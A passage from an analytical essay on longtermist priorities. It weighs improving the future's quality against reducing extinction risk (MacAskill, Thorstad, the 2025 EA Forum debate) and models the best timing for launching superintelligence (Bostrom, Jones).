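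MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, describes the case with S = 0.8 and F = 0.1 as close to his own view. Raising F to 0.125 would then do as much good as removing every risk of catastrophe, because 0.8 × 0.125 and 1 × 0.1 both equal 0.1.

The ratio is above 1 whenever S is larger than F, so better outcomes would add more value if we are further from the best feasible future than from certain survival. Someone who thinks AI has a 90 percent chance of ending humanity has an S of at most 0.1. If S is 0.1 and that person shares MacAskill's low estimate of F, the two problems are equally large. If they instead think the surviving worlds would be half as good as possible, survival is nine times as large a problem.

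Comparing equal small increases in S and F gives a lower ratio. With S = 0.8 and F = 0.1, one more percentage point of F adds 0.008 and one more point of S adds 0.001, so improving quality is 8 times as valuable, not 36. MacAskill prefers the figure of 36, which compares closing the same proportion of the gap between each value and 1. But there is no particular reason to think that the same effort would close the same proportion of both gaps.

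All of this assumes that F is positive. If F is negative, raising S lowers the expected value, and the ratio is meaningless. At S = 0.8, raising F by a point adds 0.008 whether F is positive or negative.

### How much could anyone change?

The ratio compares the sizes of two problems, and a large problem may be very hard to solve. MacAskill regards this as the strongest argument against his view. One company or country can pay for alignment research or stockpile protective equipment, but rules about AI rights or the ownership of other solar systems would probably need international agreement. Some improvements would also require sacrifices from people alive today, who might resist. Many decisions that affect the quality of the future may be made after AI has transformed the economy, when work done now could be irrelevant. Building a new field of research also takes years, and superintelligence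 may arrive sooner.

MacAskill's main reason for hope is that work on AI takeover seemed just as intractable a decade ago. He was sceptical of it then, and thinks that research and new organisations have proved him wrong. He also expects work on quality to stay neglected, because most people want to avoid dying but few care what happens to distant galaxies. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. He calculates that, by that standard, Americans would pay over $1 trillion for a reduction of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of a catastrophe that kills them all. But the government uses that figure for much smaller decisions, so it is weak evidence about what anyone would pay to prevent extinction.

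MacAskill guesses that poor quality has about 100 times the scale of non-survival, is 10 to 100 times more neglected, and is 10 to 100 times less tractable. Together, these guesses imply that extra work on quality is 10 to 1,000 times as valuable as extra work on survival. He concludes only that quality is at least in the same ballpark as survival, so he presumably doesn't put much trust in the exact figures. For someone with S = 0.1 and F = 0.5 who accepted his other guesses, extra work on quality would be about 0.01 to 1 times as valuable, so they should usually prefer to work on survival.

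The ratio also depends on how good the best feasible future is, even though nobody expects to reach it. If we discovered that this future was twice as good as we had thought, F would fall from 0.1 to 0.05 and the ratio would rise from 36 to 76, but the futures we are likely to get would be as good as before.

### What counts as zero

MacAskill assigns a value near zero to every future we don't survive. If we instead use R, the value of whatever replaces us, guaranteeing survival adds (1 − S) × (F − R). With S = 0.8 and F = 0.1, AI successors worth 0.05 would halve this gain, raising the ratio from 36 to 72. A cruel AI civilization worth −0.1 would double the gain, lowering the ratio to 18. MacAskill's definition avoids this problem by counting any future clearly above or below zero as survival, but he admits that this is unintuitive, because some AI takeovers then affect F and others affect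 S.

The possibility of aliens makes the zero harder to interpret. MacAskill measures the difference that life from Earth makes to the universe, and he thinks there is perhaps an even chance that aliens would settle our region if we did not. Suppose that without us they would use half of the resources we might use, and use them equally well, but that we would split this contested half evenly with them. A human future worth 0.1 would then add only 0.075 compared with an extinction that left the region open to aliens, because some of it would replace what the aliens would have done. An AI that filled the same space with worthless machinery would subtract 0.025, so preventing that takeover would still be worth 0.1.

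### Which worlds get saved

Multiplying S by F gives the right total if F is the average value of the worlds that survive. But it overstates the value of reducing risk if the worlds we save are worse than the ones that would have survived anyway. They could be worse, because a world that comes close to destroying itself is probably badly governed and may remain so.

MacAskill illustrates this with two equally likely states of the world. In the well-run state, the risk of catastrophe is 2 percent and the future is worth 19 percent of the best feasible one. In the badly run state, the risk is 38 percent and the future is worth 1 percent. The overall risk is 20 percent, and the plain average of the two values is 10 percent.

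Suppose we learn that a catastrophe would have happened without our intervention. Of the 20 points of risk, 19 come from the badly run state, so there is a 95 percent chance that we are in it. The expected value of the future we saved is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 19 = 1.9 percent. Reducing risk is therefore worth about a fifth of what we would estimate from the plain average. The worlds that survive without help are worth about 12 percent on average, because most of them are well run.

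Lowering the risk could also do harm, even if the expected value of the future is positive. If the badly run future is worth −2 percent, the worlds that survive without help are still worth nearly 11 percent on average, but a saved world is worth about −1 percent. MacAskill mentions this possibility because the conditions that make catastrophe likely may also make threats and vast suffering more likely. The earlier result, that anyone who thinks survival is better than extinction on average has a reason to want the risk lower, doesn't hold in this case because it assumes that saved worlds are as good as the average surviving world.

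If the danger is very severe, the worlds that survive might instead be mostly good ones. Imagine 100 possible worlds, of which 20 are well coordinated and 80 are not. Nine of the well-coordinated worlds survive and one of the others does, so S is 10 percent. If well-coordinated worlds are worth 50 and the others 5, the ten survivors are worth 45.5 on average. So someone who expects AI to kill nearly everyone could reasonably be optimistic about F, since humanity would probably survive only by handling the problem well.

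Even so, most of the 90 doomed worlds are badly coordinated, and saving one at random would produce a future worth about 10.5 on average. The future's value also depends on how the world is saved. If a treaty led governments to learn to cooperate, a world worth 5 might become one worth 50. If a reckless company adopted a technical fix at the last minute, the company would still be reckless afterward.

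MacAskill also gives a reason why saved worlds might be better than average. Nobody knows how much an ideal program could do with a given amount of computation. If it could do a great deal, dangerous AI will probably arrive sooner, but a good civilization could also produce more value with the same computers. Worlds in danger from AI would therefore tend to have more to gain. He considers this argument weaker than the one about bad governance but calls the matter debatable.

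### Does surviving this century secure a long future?

The S × F model leaves out the chance of surviving later centuries. MacAskill assumes we can't affect that chance, so it scales the value of every option equally and doesn't change how they compare. It still has an enormous effect on how much the future is worth.

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has built a critique of work on existential risk around this point. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, starts with a model that Ord developed. Every century that humanity survives is worth v, the risk of extinction is r in each century, and nothing after extinction has any value. We survive the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value is

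EV = v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk of extinction is 0.1 percent per century, the expected value of the future equals that of 999 centuries like this one. At 20 percent, it equals four such centuries, and at 90 percent, about eleven years.

Removing this century's risk completely would guarantee v this century and leave the usual prospects afterwards, for a total of v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r. The gain over the original value is v, however high r is. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 0.05v when r is 20 percent but only 0.011v when it is 90 percent. In the earlier formula, a point of risk had the same value at any level because F was fixed, but if the danger recurs every century, a higher r also lowers F.

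Thorstad finds that more generous assumptions don't help pessimists much. Cutting the risk by 90 percent in every future century, starting from 20 percent per century, would add only 45v. If the value of each century grows with the square of the number of centuries that have passed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5v when the risk is a constant 20 percent per century, but nearly 50,000v when it is 0.2 percent.

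The same reasoning undermines some famous large estimates of the value of reducing existential risk. Bostrom calculated that Earth could support 10¹⁶ more lives over the next billion years, so lowering existential risk by one in a hundred million would save a hundred million lives in expectation. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that the reduction must apply to the cumulative risk over the whole billion years. To have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep the risk below about two in a million per century. People alive today can affect this century's risk but have little control over the risk ten million centuries from now.

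A recurring danger can also make the expected value of the future negative. If the risk never falls, extinction is certain eventually, so the calculation must subtract the whole cost of extinction, L. If the population stays at eight billion, people live for a hundred years, and each death in the extinction is as bad as a whole life is good, then L equals v, the value of one century. The expected value is then negative at any constant risk above 50 percent per century, and at 90 percent it is about −0.89v. With a smaller L, the risk would have to be higher to make the expected value negative, but pessimists about AI can't simply assume that the long-run future will outweigh the deaths.

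### The time of perils

Removing this century's danger adds far more value if later centuries are much safer. Suppose humanity faces a 90 percent risk of extinction this century and a 0.01 percent risk in each later one. If it survives this century, it gets v for this century and an expected 9,999v from later ones, for a total of 10,000v. The chance of survival is one in ten, so the future has an expected value of 1,000v, about 9,000 times as much as under a constant 90 percent risk. Removing this century's danger would add 9,000v, compared with v if the risk stayed constant.

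Thorstad uses the term "time of perils" hypothesis for the assumption that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level. Both parts matter. The table shows the value of the future if risk falls to 0.01 percent per century.

| Length of the dangerous period | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 90% per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 8,000v | 1,000v |
| 2 centuries | 6,400v | 100v |
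| 5 centuries | 3,280v | 0.2v |
| 10 centuries | 1,080v | 0.11v |

If the risk is 20 percent, the future is still valuable even when the dangerous period lasts several centuries. At 90 percent, nearly all of its value depends on surviving the danger once and not having to face it again.

Thorstad doubts that risk will fall that far. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds few details about how greater wisdom would reduce the risk by several orders of magnitude. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad answers that the worst risks come from new technology rather than consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids from Earth could also direct one towards it. He adds that countries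 have an incentive to let others pay for global safety.

He explicitly sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilization under the control of something that can manage every other risk. His arguments therefore don't rule out the possibility most relevant to people who expect AI to be the main danger.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay replying to Thorstad, distinguishes dangers that last from dangers that come with a transition. We remain exposed to nuclear war for as long as the weapons exist. The arrival of superintelligence might be dangerous only once, or might never happen because superintelligence is impossible. The essay suggests a 5 or 10 percent chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. A reader who asked why the figure wasn't 0.5 or 50 percent was told that it was a subjective judgment.

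Even a small chance of lasting safety greatly raises the future's expected value. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the 90 percent danger occurs only once, with a risk of 0.01 percent per century afterwards, and a 95 percent chance that it recurs forever. The expected value is then about 0.05 × 1,000v = 50v, compared with 0.11v if we were certain that the danger recurs. Thorstad's assumption of constant risk therefore lowers the expected value much more if we are certain of it than if we treat it as one hypothesis among several.

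*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* goes further, claiming that his corrections reduce the value of preventing extinction by only a few orders of magnitude, which matters little if the future might contain 10⁵² people. (Whether such numbers should guide decisions is a separate problem.) A commenter pointed out that the argument now needs a technology that can eliminate all other risks, and that people who don't believe in superintelligence will reject it. Someone who expects a superintelligence to kill everyone can't reject the argument for that reason. But a system able to prevent every extinction could also keep a bad government in power forever, so the longest futures are not necessarily the good ones.

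Space settlement might also make humanity safer. *Space settlement and the time of perils* points out that with enough settlements, humanity could have a long future even if most of them were destroyed. Distance protects people well against a plague or an asteroid, but probably less well against a hostile AI that can travel. The essay acknowledges the argument that expansion could create new existential risks worse than present ones.

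The value of reducing risk also depends on how long the reduction lasts. Muñoz Morán calls this persistence in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, and gives the example of a law restricting computing power for AI, which the next government repeals after five years. If a 90 percent risk is spread evenly over a century and such a law halves it while in force, the chance of surviving the century rises from 10 to about 10.6 percent. This increase is worth about 60v if later centuries are safe, but less than 0.01v if the danger recurs forever.

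A short future makes both survival and better quality less valuable, because there are fewer centuries to benefit from either. A recurring danger is therefore a reason to prefer quality to survival only if the worlds we save are also the ones most likely to face the next catastrophe. MacAskill thinks they probably are.

### The debate of March 2025

In March 2025, the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, held *Existential Choices Debate Week*. Users rated how strongly they agreed or disagreed that preventing our extinction is a better use of the next available person's or donor's effort than improving the futures in which we survive.

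Much of the disagreement was about the word "our". Tremlett (2025), in *Announcing*, defined it as all intelligent life that originates on Earth, which would include conscious AIs that had killed every human and gone on to live good lives. Some voters in the *Discussion Thread* followed this definition and treated work on AI takeover as work on the quality of the future, while at least one deliberately ignored it and voted for preventing extinction. Voters with opposite priorities could therefore choose the same position on the scale, which makes any total of the votes hard to interpret.

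The definition also changes S a great deal. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), Moorhouse put the chance of extinction in this sense at much less than 1 percent this century. If S is 0.99 and F is 0.1, poor quality has 891 times the scale of non-survival. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, put the risk at about 90 percent on the default path. He expected AI successors to have no moral worth, so he counted their takeover as extinction. MacAskill thought there was at least an 80 percent chance that many conscious AIs would exist if AI took over.

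MacAskill suggested replacing the single question with four aims: making sure there is a future at all, making human-controlled futures better, making AI-controlled futures better, and making human control more likely. Others noted that the same work often serves several of these aims. Dan Keys compared preventing an AI takeover to avoiding a car crash, which is worth doing both because a crash might kill you and because it might leave you badly injured.

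People who favoured survival mostly argued that it was more tractable. Preventing extinction has a wide range of potential supporters, and many moral views recommend it. One voter was uneasy about shaping the future in any other way, because visions of the future that seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably look bad today. Colbourn argued that extinction is so close that efforts to change the long-run future have no time to work.

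MacAskill defended working on the future's quality partly because it is neglected, but in the same discussion he admitted he was uncomfortable with simply multiplying odds by value. He imagined choosing between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 90 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of a common-sense utopia twenty times the size. If value is proportional to size, the gamble has twice the expected value, but he thought there was something wrong with choosing it. He also saw serious problems with the alternative views, on which extra size adds less and less value.

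Michael St Jules preferred quality because of a person-affecting view on which future people's lives should go well if those people will exist. On this view, preventing extinction benefits only the billions of people alive now, while improving the futures in which humanity survives could benefit vastly more people. Some voters preferred quality because they thought the future was, or might be, bad on average.

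Mogensen asked which effects would last. Extinction is permanent, and if the time of perils hypothesis is true, surviving the dangerous period should have lasting effects too. A change in values or institutions could disappear within a few generations unless something locks it in. MacAskill replied that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. He argued that AI could enforce a set of institutions indefinitely or keep rulers alive, and that whoever settles a star system first might be able to hold it against all attackers. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely, though he said he hadn't thought about it much.

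## Building advanced AI now, later or never

A positive expected value doesn't justify building advanced AI if another option has a higher one. Suppose a future in which humanity survives is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. Building now at a 50 percent risk of extinction has an expected value of 50. If waiting cuts the risk only to 40 percent, its expected value is 60, minus any value lost through the delay. Waiting is still better if a future in which humanity survives remains worth more than about 83, since 0.6 × 83.3 ≈ 50.

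A third option is never to build superintelligence. A world without it might be worth 30 if some other disaster ends it early, or 70 if people slowly solve their problems by ordinary means. Building now has an expected value of 50 in either case, so it is better than never building in the first case and worse in the second.

The harm from a delay depends mostly on whose good we count. A few decades are a tiny part of what is at stake if we include future generations. But if we count only people alive today, a delay does serious harm, because about 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligence might have saved some of them.

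### If future generations count

Nick Bostrom's essay "Astronomical Waste" (2003) gives the best-known answer on the total view. It begins by arguing that delay wastes energy from stars that could be supporting people. Bostrom estimated that every second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies loses about 10¹⁴ potential human lives, even if the settlers are biological humans and not digital minds.

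Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay in building advanced AI would lose only a minute fraction of the future's potential value, while extinction would lose all of it. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

The figure is easy to check. Suppose the future would last a billion years and produce the same value in each of them. A delay of D years loses D/1,000,000,000 of the value, but only if humanity survives. If S is the chance of survival after the risk has fallen by a point, the longest delay worth accepting is

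D = 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 / S.

D is ten million years when survival is nearly certain, 20 million when S is 50 percent, and 100 million when S is 10 percent. D rises as S falls because delay loses no value in worlds that end anyway. Even if AI successors would be worth nine tenths as much as humanity's own descendants, cutting the risk by one percentage point would still justify a delay of about a million years.

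The calculation assumes that waiting is safe. If other disasters have a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year, humanity has a 63 percent chance of going extinct during a thousand-year wait. On the total view, these disasters become a reason to stop waiting long before the lost time does. It is best to build advanced AI once another year of safety work would raise the chance of a good launch by less than another year of exposure to other disasters would lower it.

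For example, suppose launching advanced AI now carries a 50 percent risk of extinction, and each year of waiting cuts that risk by a tenth. If other dangers carry a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year, waiting about 38 years gives humanity the best chance of survival. The launch risk is then just under 1 percent, and the overall chance of survival is about 95 percent, compared with 50 percent for launching now. If the other dangers are ten times as large, the best wait is about 17 years, and the launch risk is then about 9 percent.

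Binder modelled this kind of trade-off in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), where superintelligence can protect humanity against threats such as bioweapons and nuclear war. He was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. He also warned that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger risks than this, so giving them better safety techniques might not always make everyone safer.

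The case against speeding up AI still rests on "Astronomical Waste", as *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* points out. People who make that case treat AI differently from housing policy, medicine or even war because they think only AI is so closely connected to extinction. Someone who gives future generations little weight lacks this reason.

### If only people alive today count

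More than twenty years later, Bostrom (2026) considered the question from a person-affecting view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He prefers to compare building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will eventually die. Critics of AI companies often compare it to Russian roulette instead.

His simplest model offers two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine reduces everyone's chance of dying to that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. People who stayed at that level would live about 1,400 more years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises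 life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when x is below about 97 percent.

The general formula also allows life to get better or worse. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly chance of dying before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching now is better than never launching if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

The table gives the highest risk at which launching still raises quality-adjusted life expectancy.

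| Remaining life after a successful launch | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The 97 percent limit therefore comes almost entirely from the assumption about ageing. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives and leaves their quality unchanged, the limit is 33 percent. Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infectious diseases, or let people store backup copies of their minds. He may be right if superintelligence can do everything its builders hope. But someone who thinks success would probably bring good medicine and not an end to ageing should use a limit much closer to the one in the second row.

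### Choosing a date

People can also launch later, after more safety research. In Bostrom's timing model, each year of waiting makes the launch safer but allows more people to die first. Let p₀ be the risk of extinction from launching today, and let r be the rate at which safety work reduces it. Expected remaining life from a launch after t years is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁.

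The first part is the life that people can expect during the wait. The second is the chance of living until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best date is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or today, if that expression is zero or negative.

Rearranging the formula shows that people should launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r), however high it was to begin with. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, this threshold is about 19 percent, which takes 9.4 years to reach from a starting risk of 50 percent and 15.5 years from 95 percent. The threshold is about 3 percent if safety work removes half the remaining risk each year, and about 69 percent if it removes a hundredth.

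Very fast and very slow progress both favour an early launch. When progress is fast, the danger is soon gone, and when it is slow, people die waiting for an improvement that hardly comes. The longest wait in the basic model is 58 years, for a risk of 99 percent that falls by a thousandth of its level each year. If the risk is 99 percent and never falls, the best choice is never to launch. (For a risk of 95 percent that falls by a hundredth each year, the table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a wait of 14.3 years, but the formula gives about 31.)

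The model probably overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It gives everyone a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, because that produces an average of 40 more years of life. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of the world's population. Most people alive today will die in old age, later than the model assumes. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years with the model's death rate and about 20 years with a rate of 0.8 percent. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so the best wait is somewhere between the two.

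### Discounting, better lives and diminishing returns

Bostrom then changes his assumptions about how much a year of life is worth. Each row of the table adds an assumption to those above it and shows the best length of time to wait.

| Assumption | Risk 20%, falling by a tenth a year | Risk 50%, falling by a tenth a year | Risk 50%, falling by a hundredth a year | Risk 80%, falling by a hundredth a year |
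|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | No wait | 14.3 years |
| People discount later years by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| Life after success is twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years | No wait | 27.1 years |
| Extra years have diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

Discounting favours waiting because it reduces the value of the distant benefits of a successful launch. A person who values next year 3 percent more than the year after gives almost no weight to the year 3000. If we apply this discount to the choice between launching now and never, the highest risk worth taking falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent. If life after a successful launch is twice as good as life today, the limit rises again to about 72 percent. But if the improvement is large enough, discounting instead favours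 an earlier launch, because an impatient person doesn't want to wait for the better life.

Diminishing returns also favour waiting. A person with 30 years left would gain more from another ten than someone with 1,390 years left, and few people would toss a coin to double their remaining life or die immediately. Bostrom represents this with a standard utility function, in which the value of a life of T years is proportional to T^(1 − γ). A higher γ means extra years lose value faster. In his main case, he sets γ at 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics.

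That is a mild degree of caution. Someone with a γ of 0.26 would refuse the coin toss but would accept a 39 percent chance of immediate death for a 61 percent chance of doubling their remaining life. Many people would find that reckless. A higher γ matters a great deal in the choice between a certain 40 years and a gamble on 1,400:

| γ | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 0.26 | 93% |
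| 0.5 | 83% |
| 0.9 | 30% |

Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion doesn't radically change his results. This is true for the values of the risk-aversion parameter γ that he uses, but the results change completely as γ approaches 1. His cautious chooser also takes enormous risks when safety work is slow. If the risk starts at 80 percent and falls by a hundredth each year, the best plan is to launch the AI when the chance of killing everyone is 58 percent.

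### The old, the sick and the poor

The best date to launch advanced AI differs from person to person. An 85-year-old may have no later chance to benefit, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait decades. People whose lives are going badly also have less to lose. Many theories of social policy give extra weight to benefits for the badly off, and Bostrom thinks this weighting favours an earlier launch. The old and the sick have little time to wait, and poor people have fewer years left on average than rich people, even though poor countries have younger populations.

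This depends on what makes someone badly off. If a person who dies at 25 has missed out on far more than one who dies at 85, priority should perhaps go to the young, who would prefer to wait. Bostrom discusses a version of this idea in which a life is like a cup that is full at about 70. He rejects it because he thinks people confuse age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Those patients clearly valued more life, but the study asked about months, so it is weak evidence on whether the tenth century of a life would be worth as much as the first.

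Bostrom thinks the effects of concern for family roughly cancel out. Grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, who may want an earlier one for the sake of their grandparents.

### Hurrying first and pausing later

Safety research may go faster once a dangerous system exists, because researchers can test the system and use it to help with their work. Bostrom therefore separates the time until developers can build AGI (artificial general intelligence) from any pause before they deploy it. In one of his scenarios, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months of the pause, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent a year for the next five years and 2 percent a year after that. If AGI is available now and the initial risk is 20 or 50 percent, the best pause is 1.3 years, which is when the rate drops to 5 percent. If the initial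 risk is 80 percent or more, the best pause is 6.3 years.

In another scenario, AGI would normally arrive in five years and the risk today is 50 percent. If people could speed up its development, the best plan in the model would be to reach AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". By his assumed rates, this plan carries a 26 percent risk of extinction at launch. Waiting the five years and then pausing for just as long would lower the risk to 20 percent. On the person-affecting view, launching five years sooner can justify the extra six points of extinction risk. The total view would firmly reject that trade, because it treats a reduction of even one point as worth millions of years of delay.

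Launching on a fixed date is also worse than following a plan that responds to evidence. In another model, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, but researchers test it each time they cut its risk by another fifth. A system with a 30 percent chance of causing catastrophe fails a test 30 percent of the time, so repeated tests can identify very dangerous systems but can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. In the scenario where AGI is available now, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. With somewhat faster safety progress, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk, because people can launch early after good results. In both cases, testing has a higher expected utility than a fixed date, provided that whoever is in charge delays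 the launch when a test fails.

Medicine could also change the best date, because people would have much less reason to hurry if they found a way to stop ageing without superintelligence. In the scenario with AGI available now and a 50 percent risk, lowering everyone's death rate to that of a 20-year-old extends the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 if people discount the future by 1.5 percent a year instead of 3. Several readers objected that Bostrom treats this as a side case and never estimates how likely such medicine is in the next few decades. The objection is fair, since a good chance of such medicine would weaken the comparison with surgery by giving the patient a chance to recover without an operation.

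### What the threshold does and does not claim

Bostrom told one reader that the simple model shows only that, under its assumptions, launching superintelligence would raise life expectancy if the risk were below 97 percent, not that a risk that high would be acceptable. He left out future generations, which he planned to analyze separately, and what he calls "arcane" matters, such as digital minds and aliens. In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he added that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thinks it is worth working out because it may be one part of a more plausible ethics.

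The thresholds also apply to the chance of extinction, not misalignment. A misaligned AI might leave some or all people alive, so Bostrom suggests that even a 100 percent chance of misalignment could be tolerable. That would require the survivors to live long and reasonably good lives, which is a large assumption.

A commenter named cousin_it argued that the model leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. The general formula can include them by lowering the average quality of life after a launch that people survive. If nine such launches in ten lead to lives as good as today's, and the tenth leads to lives nine times as bad as today's are good, the average quality is zero (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9), and no risk is worth taking, however many extra years people would gain.

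The model also assumes that everyone gets the longer life. If only a tenth of people receive it and the rest live the usual 40 years, average remaining life after success is 176 years instead of 1,400. The limit then falls to about 77 percent, even before considering whether it is fair to risk everyone's life to benefit a tenth of them.

Another reader imagined an AI that kills 97 percent of people for certain and gives the other 3 percent 1,400 years each. In the simple model, this is as good as a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and a 3 percent chance that everyone lives that long. Most people would be appalled by the first option. Yet anyone who cares about future generations should think the second is worse, because in the first about 240 million people survive, enough for humanity to continue. Bostrom answered that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing a technology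 to develop, and that the first option leaves people with extremely unequal lives. These are reasons to think the first option is worse than the model implies, but they don't make the second attractive.

### What existing people want

A person-affecting view can take the future into account, since people alive today care about it. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being but mostly ignores their other preferences. Häggström cares about future generations himself, but Bostrom's model leaves that preference out. He suspects that the average person would not accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in order to live to 1,000. He may be right, though he doesn't cite a survey.

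The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar point in the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said that people want their children to be happy, don't want the world to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. He also used Bostrom's comparison with surgery to argue against him, because a surgeon asks what the patient wants before operating. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but replied that they also want their parents to live, that AI could explain the world to them better than anyone does now, and that the patient in his comparison still makes the final decision.

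A little concern for later generations changes the result a lot. In the basic model, with a 50 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait for people who care only about themselves is 9.4 years. This gives them about 910 more years of life on average and a 19 percent chance that the launch kills everyone. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that life expectancy for later generations, which would still leave them more than 800 years, they could wait about 19.5 years and reduce the risk to about 6 percent.

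Whether people care that much is partly an empirical question. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in the same discussion that they do, and that hardly any politician would be indifferent if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. He added that Bostrom's reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble humanity's survival on remote hopes of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people centuries away, and often leave later generations in debt. Another participant cited falling birth rates and a study by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked directly did not rate extinction as uniquely bad, though many more did when told that the future would otherwise be long and good. The study is some evidence for Habryka's side, because people seem to care about the distant future when they think about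 it, though they don't do so often.

Häggström's other complaint is about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, though he wouldn't require everyone to agree, since that would amount to a ban. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. Calculating what would benefit people doesn't replace asking them, just as a doctor who has estimated a patient's life expectancy still needs the patient's consent.

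Several critics expect people to quote the headline without the conditions. Häggström calls Bostrom's statement that he is only exploring one perspective a "deniability clause". Habryka pointed out that the paper often omits its conditions, for example when it calls surgery the appropriate comparison without adding "on a person-affecting view". Bostrom conceded to Kulveit that misuse was plausible, but defended working out what a theory implies, as he had done for the impersonal view in "Astronomical Waste". This is a reasonable defence of the models but a weaker one of the comparison with surgery, which presents a result for one moral view as though it held in general.

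### What economists conclude

Economists have mostly asked how much extinction risk people should accept for the sake of wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones considered an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. People can switch it off at any time and keep their gains. He assumed a year of life is currently worth about six times a year's consumption.

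Running the AI for one more year permanently raises consumption by 10 percent. It also adds a 1 percent chance of losing everything, which is an expected loss of 1 percent of the value of life. The gain and the loss are equal when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, so people should switch the AI off at that point. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and life becomes more valuable in comparison. How soon they reach that point depends on how fast the value of extra consumption declines, which economists measure with γ.

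| γ for consumption | Best time to run the AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2 or 3, well-being has an upper limit, and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it. This change in γ therefore reduces the acceptable risk from one in three to one in fifty.

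The limit still applies if AI makes people infinitely rich overnight. With γ at 2 and Jones's other figures, infinite wealth would raise well-being by only a sixth, so it would justify a one-off extinction risk of at most one in seven, or 14 percent. If the same AI also doubled everyone's lifespan, the highest worthwhile risk would rise to 57 percent, because people who already have plenty of money value extra years much more than extra money.

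This explains most of the apparent conflict between Bostrom and the economists. Growiec and Prettner's planner, who often rejects any risk that can't be reduced to zero, chooses between levels of consumption. Bostrom's patients choose between 40 and 1,400 years of life, and he assumes the value of extra years declines slowly. Someone who expects AI to bring mainly wealth should therefore accept little risk even on a person-affecting view, while someone who expects it to end ageing could accept a lot.

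### Slowing down in practice

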